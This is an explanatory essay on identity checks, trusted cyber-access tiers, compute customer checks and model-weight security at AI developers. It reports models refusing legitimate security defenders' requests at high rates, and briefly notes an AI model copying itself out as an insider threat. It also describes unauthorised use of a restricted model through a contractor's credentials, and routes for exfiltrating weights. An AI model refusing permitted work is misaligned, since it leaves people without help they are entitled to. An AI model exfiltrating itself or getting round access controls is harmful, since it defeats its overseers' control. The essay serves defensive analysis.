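The AI company usually has a specialist firm check the customer's identity. The customer photographs a passport, driving licence or identity card with a phone. Software reads the name, date of birth and document number, compares the layout with genuine documents of that type, and looks for signs of editing. The customer may then have to take a live selfie. The software checks it for signs of a mask, a printed photo or a generated video, and scores how closely the face matches the one on the document. A higher pass mark stops more impostors but also wrongly rejects more of the honest customers whose document photo is ten years old.

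A photograph of an identity document is fairly weak evidence, because software can only judge whether a picture of, say, a driving licence looks right. Most modern passports contain a chip with data that the issuing government has signed. A forger can't produce that signature, just as a phisher can't produce a passkey's, because neither has the private key.

OpenAI and Anthropic both accept driving licences but refuse scans, screenshots and digital identity cards. That makes sense for a check that relies on photographs, since a photo of a phone screen proves very little. But many digital licences carry the issuer's signature, and a company that checked the signature directly would have better evidence than a photo of the plastic card.

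To check a business customer, the AI or cloud company compares the firm's legal name, address and registration number with official records. Those records are often public, so anyone can copy a real firm's details, and the applicant must also show a connection to the firm. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, someone who verifies an organisation needs their own photo ID and may have to take a selfie. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lists official business documents and evidence that the applicant is authorised to act for the firm, and says the review may include compliance or risk screening.

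### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their customers

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced an identity check for organisations that use its programming interface. Organisations that passed could use its most advanced models and some additional features. According to Singh (2025), OpenAI said the purpose was to reduce unsafe use of AI. Someone from the organisation had to show a government ID from a country that OpenAI's interface supports, and each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), OpenAI had recently said it would remove accounts of users from China and North Korea.

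OpenAI's earlier 90-day limit allowed one person to verify about four organisations a year. OpenAI now lets an individual verify only one account or organisation, and it may block access after repeated attempts. An operator can use one phone number for several fake accounts, but needs a new identity for each one under this rule. OpenAI now has separate checks for people and businesses, and some products require both. Customers who fail a check keep the access they already had.

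Ordinary chat users seldom face these checks. OpenAI occasionally asks for a government ID to confirm that someone is eligible to use its services, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says it makes no exceptions. Anthropic began asking some Claude users for ID and a live selfie in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. A privacy policy that took effect on 8 July covers these checks for free and paid consumer accounts.

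Anthropic says it is introducing identity checks for "a few use cases". It may ask customers to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks on the platform. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* pointed out that Anthropic hadn't specified the use cases. A company has some reason to keep its fraud triggers secret, because fraudsters who knew them would avoid them. It has less reason to withhold which features require ID, since a developer may build a product on Claude before finding out.

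Checking the identities of only some customers seems right for a chat assistant. Most users ask for nothing that would help a criminal, and checking all of them would mean collecting hundreds of millions of identity documents to find a small number of abusers. The company learns more per document if it asks only when an account looks like part of a group, uses the model on an industrial scale, or requests a model with fewer safeguards.

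### Less restricted models for security workers

Security testers and attackers both need to write code that exploits flaws, so AI companies block many requests for it, including honest ones. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded with programmes that relax the safeguards for customers they have vetted.

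OpenAI's programme is called Trusted Access for Cyber and, since August 2026, also Daybreak Access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how vetting affected the models' responses in May. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 refused to write a working demonstration of a published software flaw. With trusted access, it wrote the demonstration but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separate model for specialised users, built a tool for attacking live websites and tested it on a local service that had the flaw.

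In August OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved customers its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the system that screens cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less and to perform better at some specialised tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed requests in an internal test of advanced techniques, such as getting round a sign-in check:

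| Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

On this test, Blue gives an attacker almost no extra help, because the model still refuses. The test doesn't cover the defensive work OpenAI recommends Blue for, so the tier may still help its users a good deal. The large increase in risk comes with Red, so a stolen or wrongly approved Red account would do far more harm than a Blue one.

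OpenAI tightened the sign-in rules in steps. The first rule, from 1 June 2026, covered only individuals using its most capable and permissive cyber models, who could meet it using Advanced Account Security with software passkeys. The second, from 1 September, requires hardware keys for all individual Daybreak accounts, Blue or Red. It applies only to individuals, although Yubico (2026) described it as covering all members. Yubico also gave 1 September as the date it took effect, but OpenAI later gave existing users until 1 October. Members who don't comply go back to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

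Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until 6 October 2026, when the company changed it to three tiers. The table compares these tiers with OpenAI's programme, using each company's published terms.

| | OpenAI Daybreak | Anthropic Defense Access | Anthropic Red Team Access | Anthropic Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Blue: defence. Red: vulnerability research and authorised testing | Defence, including malware analysis | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Authorised high-risk tests of systems such as power grids |
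| Who can apply | Adults on a paid plan, and organisations | Individuals on a paid plan, and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Identity check | Individuals: government ID and other signals. Organisations: a separate process | Individuals: photo ID and possibly a selfie. Organisations: business verification | Business verification and proof of testing work | Business verification and in-depth review with the US government |
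| Sign-in | Individuals: Advanced Account Security and a hardware key. Organisations: may attest to phishing-resistant single sign-on | MFA of any kind; phishing-resistant MFA from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant MFA | Phishing-resistant MFA and single sign-on |
| API keys | Organisations: a key from an approved project | Replaced at least every seven days; none from 15 December 2026 | Replaced at least every seven days, or turned off | Replaced at least every seven days, or turned off |
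| Approved users | A list agreed with OpenAI | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

The entry on API keys for Anthropic's two upper tiers reflects a conflict in the company's *Cyber Verification Program*. The application rules tell these organisations to replace their keys at least weekly, but the set-up instructions tell them to turn keys off. Perhaps the ban covers only the workspace where people use the less restricted models, and the weekly rule covers the organisation's other keys. In either case, Anthropic wants software to use workload identity federation instead of API keys.

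Organisations using OpenAI can still call the models with an API key. *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* requires the key to come from an approved project for internal use, which limits what a stolen key can reach. OpenAI requires individuals to use a hardware key, which is stricter than Anthropic's rules for them. Anthropic's rules for programs will be stricter than OpenAI's.

For its Red Team tier, Anthropic also requires accounts on the customer's own email domain, devices the customer controls, limits on outgoing network connections, and background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds managed devices with malware protection. A firm that hires outside testers can't lend them its access, because Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply in its own name. These rules address the weakness in the reported Mythos Preview incident, where people got in through a contractor's legitimate access.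 But the new rules don't immediately cover everyone, because members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier restricted programme, can keep using their existing models under their old terms.

Anthropic relies on organisations to attest that they meet most of these requirements, but it can enforce some itself. Its console keeps the programme switched off in any workspace with the wrong key settings. If an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes some users. Administrators count towards the limit, which gives firms a reason to have fewer. Anthropic can't verify in this way whether a firm ran a background check, so a dishonest or careless firm could falsely claim that it had.

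Applicants for Red Team Access must also show that testing is their real work. A testing firm can cite an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs at least two testers with recognised certificates, and has done recent work for a client. These records are harder to fake than a passport, because an impostor would have to build up a false history with several independent bodies.

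Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, but says Red Team reviews are taking longer. OpenAI says it considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks, and how much the applicant could strengthen the wider security community.

Both companies also have to decide who may use the models through an approved customer. OpenAI now lets firms such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build the models into their security products and services. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service. It accepts services in which the approved firm's staff run the model, and some defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw answers. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. These customers have not passed Anthropic's check, so each product would need its own safeguards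 against malicious users.

### Customer checks for rented computing power

A person who can't get access to a restricted model can download an open one, remove its safeguards and run it on rented computers. A group with more money can rent thousands of chips and train its own model. In both cases, the cloud company is the only business that deals with the customer, so the AI companies' checks don't apply. The cloud company already knows how many chips the customer rents, for how long, and who pays.

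Checks work best for the largest customers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used 10²⁶ calculations as a provisional mark for training runs that needed attention. Suppose a modern chip does 10¹⁵ calculations a second, achieves 40% of that in practice, and rents for $2 an hour. The run would then need:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours, or about $139 million

Few customers spend that much, and they already negotiate contracts with the cloud company. Asking who owns the customer and what it plans to train would add very little to the cost. The researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed similar checks in 2023 for customers above a threshold of computing power.

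A threshold this high can't stop someone from running an existing model, which may take a single machine that rents for a few dollars or tens of dollars an hour. Thousands of ordinary businesses rent such machines every day. A customer can also split a large job between accounts or cloud companies, so the companies would need to know who controls each account and, in some cases, share information with each other.

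The US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule in January 2024 that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and the people who ultimately own them. The companies would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, phone numbers and network addresses, and require their foreign resellers to do the same. They would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would have affected American customers too, because a cloud company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them for information.

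The department took comments until the end of April 2024 and had not issued a final rule when the administration changed in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the 2023 order, which was the basis for the reports about AI training. He left in place the order he had signed in January 2021, at the end of his first term, which told the department to propose the identity checks. That order doesn't itself require cloud companies to check anyone. In May 2025 the department said in guidance that cloud companies may need an export licence if they know that a customer based in China will use advanced chips to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The guidance also listed warning signs, which give careful companies a reason to ask customers questions.

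Congress has focused on a gap in US export law, which controls the sale of advanced chips to China more clearly than it controls renting them out over the internet. The Remote Access Security Act would let the government control remote use as it does sales. The House passed one version in 2024, which lapsed when that Congress ended, and another in January 2026, which then needed the Senate's approval. The bill doesn't specify an identity check, but a cloud company could hardly obey such controls without finding out who its customers are.

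The largest cloud companies already do some checking without a law requiring it. They ask a new customer for an email address, a phone number and usually a payment card, and they give new accounts little or no allowance of the most powerful chips. A customer who wants more has to request it, and staff may ask why. These checks and limits protect the companies from unpaid bills and slow down anyone who opens a new account to rent a large cluster. They do less to stop a thief who takes over an established account with a large allowance.

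### Bought identities and forged documents

A determined attacker can use a real person's identity, with or without that person's consent. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers use 68 stolen American identities to get remote jobs at more than 300 companies. Employers sent laptops to Chapman's home, and the workers controlled them from abroad. An employer in that position would have believed it had checked the employee and controlled the device, two of the things Anthropic asks its Red Team customers to confirm.

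Forged documents can also pass. In February 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that its journalist had bought a generated picture of an identity document for $15 and used it to pass the check at a cryptocurrency exchange. That single case doesn't show how often forgeries succeed. In a 2014 US government test, undercover investigators applied for subsidised health insurance by phone and online under invented identities, and got it in 11 of 12 cases. Those checks were weaker, relying mainly on typed details and questions, with no selfie. OpenAI and Anthropic give no figures in their help pages for how many forgeries get past their checks.

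If each of the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported had needed one such document at $15, and every document had passed, the total would have been $360,000. That is roughly a hundred times the estimate for texted codes in the same case, but only about two cents per exchange. A company building a competing model could afford that, but a petty cheat who wants to resell free credits probably couldn't.

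Identity checks deter small operators and raise costs for large ones, though large ones can still get through. The checks also give investigators more evidence. Two hundred accounts opened with two hundred purchased identities may share a template, a background or a camera, and the verification firm may notice this even if the AI company doesn't. The company also has to repeat the check later, because the original selfie can't show that a verified person has since sold the account and handed over the security key. A new selfie before an unusual request might reveal the sale, but it would add inconvenience and mean storing more images.

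Companies that verify customers also make mistakes. In August 2026 OpenAI told some Daybreak Blue users that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process. It removed their access and asked some of them to apply again under the current rules. It apologised and said the error was its own. The users lost a tool they may have been using to defend a company, and OpenAI had been relying on a faulty check.

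### Privacy and breaches

Every identity check creates another copy of documents that a thief can use to pass later checks. Customers can change a leaked password, but not their face or date of birth. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that a breach at a customer service contractor might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. In June 2024, 404 Media reported that administrator credentials for the identity verification company AU10TIX had been exposed online for more than a year.

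Anthropic verifies customers through a firm called Persona, which collects and stores their documents and selfies. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them, and says it doesn't copy the images or use them to train models. Anthropic's staff can view the records when they need to, for example in an appeal. OpenAI uses Persona too, for its security programme. A specialist may protect documents better than an AI company would, but a breach at Persona could affect customers of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

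A company can check customers without seeing their documents. For age checks, Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* says that Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail and never sees the ID or the image. A pass alone isn't enough to enforce a ban, because the company couldn't tell whether a new applicant was someone it had already removed. The firm that does the checks could solve this by giving the AI company a random number that stays the same for each person, without giving the name. An investigator with a court order could still get the name from the firm. But people would have to trust the firm, and the documents would still exist.

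Linking an account to a legal name can itself endanger some people. A dissident may use a chat assistant to draft a leaflet, and someone else may ask about an illness or an abusive partner. If the account carries their name, anyone who gets into it, or can compel the company to hand over its records, learns who asked. NIST's guidelines allow anonymous accounts where a service doesn't need the name, which is usually true of ordinary conversation with a chat assistant but not of work with a less restricted cyber model. Anthropic requires members of its programme to let it keep data so that it can look for misuse, but exempts some organisations.

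### People wrongly shut out

The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have a document from a country that the AI company doesn't support. Even people with a valid document can fail an identity check. In 2024, researchers working with the US General Services Administration published a 3,991-person test of five commercial products that compare a selfie with an identity document. Two products worked about equally well for all the groups in the study, but one of them still wrongly rejected 10.5% of people, give or take 4.5 points. A third product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others.

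When few applicants are impostors, most of the people who fail an identity check are honest. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of them are impostors, and the check wrongly rejects 10.5% of honest applicants. Suppose it also catches 90% of the impostors, a figure invented for this example. It then rejects about 1,040 honest people and 90 impostors, so about 92% of the people it rejects are honest.

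If people could retry once and each attempt were independent, only about 110 honest people would fail twice, but the number of impostors who got in would rise from 10 to 19. Real attempts aren't independent, because a person whose face the software handles badly will often fail again, as will a poor forgery. So a company also needs staff to review the cases that keep failing.

Anthropic allows several attempts, and customers who still can't pass can contact its staff. Applicants it rejects for its cyber programme can reapply after seven days. OpenAI's August instructions for Daybreak allowed no retries or appeals, and its support staff can't change a result. For the API check, OpenAI says it will explain any right to retry in the notice it sends the customer. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a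 developer described being rejected on the first attempt, with no retry, after the process had appeared to succeed. We can't tell from one post how common this is, but a strict check with no appeal will probably produce many such cases.

A refusal does less harm to most people if they keep ordinary access, as they do at both companies. It does more harm to a security researcher whose competitors have passed the check. Anthropic may also refuse an organisation because of the legal environment where it operates, because a government could force it to share access, or because it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. An honest firm can't change some of these things. Individuals can't get Red Team Access at all, while OpenAI's programme is more generous to them.

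### Users who leave for open models

Strict identity checks may push people to models they can download and run without asking anyone. Honest defenders might leave because the application takes weeks, and attackers because they don't want to show a passport. The AI company can then no longer see what either group is doing or close their accounts. Checks on customers who rent computing power would reveal little of this activity, since many open models run on a single machine.

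This objection is weaker the more the restricted model outperforms open ones. If GPT-5.6-Cyber can find flaws that no open model can, an attacker who switches to an open model to avoid the check loses that ability, so the check has worked. If an open model is nearly as good, the check mostly inconveniences the defenders who stay. OpenAI and Anthropic could test this by running the best open models on the same tasks before each renewal of the rules. They could then drop the passport check for any capability that open models have matched and keep it for the rest.

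## What controls do the weights of a model need?

An AI company can close a stolen account, but it can't take back model weights that a thief has copied. The thief can run the model where the company can't see the prompts, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

Running a stolen model costs far less than training one. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2024) cite an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $78 million, and put the cost of running a frontier model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief also needs the model's architecture, which describes how the weights fit together, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

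### Who can reach the weights

The engineer in the earlier examples signs in as a customer and never accesses the weights file. The engineer's prompts go to a serving program, which holds the weights in its chips' memory and sends back only text. The developer's own researchers need more direct access because they retrain the model and study how it works. RAND notes that popular debugging and research software requires full access to the weights.

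Cloud company staff maintain the machines, contractors may work on any part of the system, and some customers want a copy in their own data centre. A developer may therefore keep several copies for different purposes, and a thief only has to steal the least protected one.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Only four involve tricking people out of credentials, guessing them, finding them exposed or expanding the access they give. The others include software flaws, bribery, tampered equipment and armed break-ins. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level (SL) to stop each class. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

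| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main identity and access controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Password plus a texted or app code; access only for relevant staff; a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate efforts | Hardware security key for each sensitive action, or again after about a minute; weights only on servers |
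| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Narrow interfaces in place of file access; approval by a second person; no permanent access rights; background checks |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; a 24-hour wait before changes to the interface; no one person or pair can reach the machines alone |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation except for serving customers; supervised access for everyone; no way to recover a lost key |

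A developer that makes every employee use a hardware key for every sensitive action therefore meets only the sign-in requirement of SL2. That level does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system protected that way.

At SL3, nobody can open or download the weights file directly. Instead, a serving program accepts and returns text. Researchers who need more freedom can run their own code on a machine that returns only a small quota of data, or work in a sealed room with no outside connections. The security team has to review each function that users can call, because even one that returns a single weight would let a user copy the whole model by calling it repeatedly.

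RAND suggests that at most 100 people should have the quota-limited access, 50 should be able to use the sealed room, and 20 should be able to make copies. Its experts disagreed strongly about these numbers. Some said weights can't be secure unless only a few dozen people have access, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical.

Requiring a second person's approval stops an employee from changing the security code on their own. But an attacker who controls two employees' laptops could propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight. The 24-hour wait at SL4 gives other staff a chance to see the change and block it.

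These levels are based on expert judgement, not on trials of protected systems. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5.

### Later revisions

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft from a non-profit task force that works with AI companies. It sets out what to prepare years in advance to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. The task force plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people and up to $1 billion.

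Under the draft, the developer's whole research network stays off the internet. Inside it, "weight enclaves" run only code that staff have tested and signed. At least two people must approve operations on the weights, one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Each enclave stays in one building, and large transfers between buildings go by encrypted disk. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

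Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet staff well enough to resist a foreign intelligence service, and say it may need government help. They also count an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but their draft has no measures specifically for this threat.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later essay for the US think tank IFP, Nevo warns that AI will make attackers with fewer resources more capable. If so, controls that RAND thought adequate against criminals in 2024 may need to be stronger now. Standards for the middle levels are still in development. For a July workshop, NIST (2026) listed talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on a government framework for AI data centres.

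### Is a strong sign-in enough?

Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that all its staff had used security keys since early 2017, and that none had since lost a work account to phishing. But the keys did not stop Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who was authorized to sign in, from copying confidential documents about the company's AI chips and software between 2022 and 2023. According to US prosecutors, he pasted text into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

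Limits on outgoing data wouldn't have stopped him either, because documents are tiny compared with weights. A later RAND report extends the security levels to this kind of knowledge, which is harder to contain because it is spread across code, messages and people's memories.

An infected computer gives an outsider the same advantage. In 2022 a thief broke into LastPass, the password manager company, through an employee's home computer, which ran media software with a flaw that the maker had fixed more than two years earlier. LastPass said the thief recorded the employee's master password as it was typed, after the employee had passed multi-factor authentication. Only four people, including this employee, had access to the keys the thief wanted, so limiting access to a few people did not prevent the theft. For weights, a narrow interface limits the damage, because a thief in the employee's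 session can do only what the interface allows.

A breach at a supplier can let attackers bypass sign-in. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge session tokens and read email at about 25 organisations, without needing the customers' passwords or second factors. An AI developer that keeps weights with a cloud company faces the same risk unless it controls the decryption keys itself.

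The known cases involving models and their weights also turn mostly on people who had legitimate access.

| Case | What got out | How | Did anyone defeat a sign-in check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Meta gave them to approved researchers, and someone posted them online | No |
| A Mistral model, 2024 | A compressed copy of the weights | Mistral said that an early customer's employee leaked it | No |
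| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of the model, not its weights | A contractor's credentials and a guessed web address | Not in the reported account |

In the Mythos Preview case, both monitoring and the limits on a contractor's account seem to have failed. The group said it gained access on 7 April, according to Tech Brew (2026), and The Next Web reported that the group used the model regularly from then until Bloomberg published its story on 21 April. If so, Anthropic did not cut off the group's access during two weeks of use.

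Three cases are too few to show how weights usually leak. They are also the kind most likely to become public, because people posted the files or told a journalist. Many of RAND's national security experts said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Slowing the copy down

Large models take up terabytes, so a developer can limit how fast data leaves the place where it keeps them. The time a thief needs is:

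time = file size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second

Copying one terabyte of weights over a connection limited to 100 megabits a second takes at least 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. That is long enough for an alarm to go off and for on-call staff to cut the connection, but a thief who starts on a Friday night may finish if nobody watches at weekends.

The thief may not need the whole terabyte. Many models work acceptably with each weight rounded from 16 bits to four, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the file. The table compares the 100-megabit limit with RAND's suggested limit for SL4, which allows no more than about 5% of the file's size to leave in a year.

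| What the thief copies | At 100 megabits a second | At 5% of the file a year |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 gigabytes | 22 hours | 20 years |
| A four-bit copy of 250 gigabytes | 5.6 hours | 5 years |
| A useful part of 100 gigabytes | 2.2 hours | 2 years |

The stricter limit would protect the weights even if nobody noticed the theft for months, but it would leave little capacity for customers. Five per cent of a terabyte over a year is about 1,600 bytes a second, or some 400 tokens, enough for about 13 simultaneous replies at 30 tokens a second each. A developer could serve more people from many separate installations, each with its own limit, but a thief inside several of them could take a different part of the weights from each. This helps explain why some of RAND's experts considered such limits cheap and very effective, while others considered them useless and harmful to ordinary work.

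Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying out a disk, so RAND adds searches for unauthorised devices at SL3 and a ban on phones and USB sticks near the machines at SL4.

### Tying the weights to approved hardware

A developer can keep the weights encrypted wherever they are stored and release the decryption key only to approved machines, so that a thief who copies the file can't run the model. It is difficult, however, to verify that a request for the key comes from an approved machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on a security feature of AMD's server chips, explains that without this check a dishonest operator could change the program before loading it, or run it unencrypted while claiming it was encrypted.

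Attestation, which lets a website check the make of a security key, can also check what a server has loaded, by having a key built into the server's chip sign a record of it. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes Targon, a computer rental service that uses attestation on machines owned by other people. Each virtual machine receives its decryption key only after it passes the check.

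In September 2026 the security company OPAQUE released an open standard that applies the idea to weights, the Weight Custody Manifest. It is for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes an exchange that works like this:

1. The program that will run the model asks a key broker for a challenge that works only once.
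2. The processor, and the AI chip if the developer requires it, signs a record that contains the challenge, a measurement of the program and a key for that launch.
3. The broker checks the signatures, the manufacturers' certificates, and whether anything is out of date or revoked.
4. If everything matches the developer's conditions, the broker sends the decryption key in a form that only that program can open. If anything differs, it sends nothing.

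The developer can also withdraw access later if the conditions change. That stops further releases of the key, but it can't retrieve weights that someone has already extracted.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the broker and the program in a single process on an ordinary computer, with made-up attestation records and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests check the logic of the protocol but skip the cryptographic check of the AI chip. Pogorelec points out that a developer would have to test the machine it plans to use.

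A more serious limit is that the broker can't distinguish a genuine chip from an attacker who has extracted its signing key. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secrets from fully updated Intel and AMD servers, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a customer has when it runs the model in its own building. OPAQUE designed the standard to protect the model from the customer.

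Hardware checks also don't show whether an approved program is safe. The chip will attest to a program even if it lets its user print the weights. RAND's conditions at SL4 are therefore stricter. The protected environment must run only audited code that outputs only the model's answers, and it must resist physical attack, which AI chips did not do in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues found that gaps remained in March 2026. For instance, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory.

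### What developers say they do

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its "ASL-3" security standard and said it had put in place more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on how fast data can leave. It had narrowed the standard that same month to exclude insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The similarity in name to RAND's SL3 is misleading, because SL3 covers those insiders.

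OpenAI gave its most detailed public description of its controls in June 2024. It said that access to weights needed several approvals, that staff permissions could expire automatically, and that its research systems could connect only to approved internet addresses. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people close to the company, that OpenAI had gone further by isolating some technology on offline computers and blocking internet connections by default. In an earlier statement quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said it shared its most capable models' weights only with Microsoft and gave everyone else access through its API.

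Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's security levels. It recommended about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, and about SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These are targets for future models and don't describe how current models are protected.

Outside checks are much more limited. OpenAI said in March 2025 that it had hired the security firm SpecterOps to attack its systems in realistic tests. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for independent testing by expert hackers. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Anthropic's ASL-3 announcement gave any results. Both companies hold general security certifications, which show that an auditor reviewed their procedures but not whether a determined employee could steal a model.
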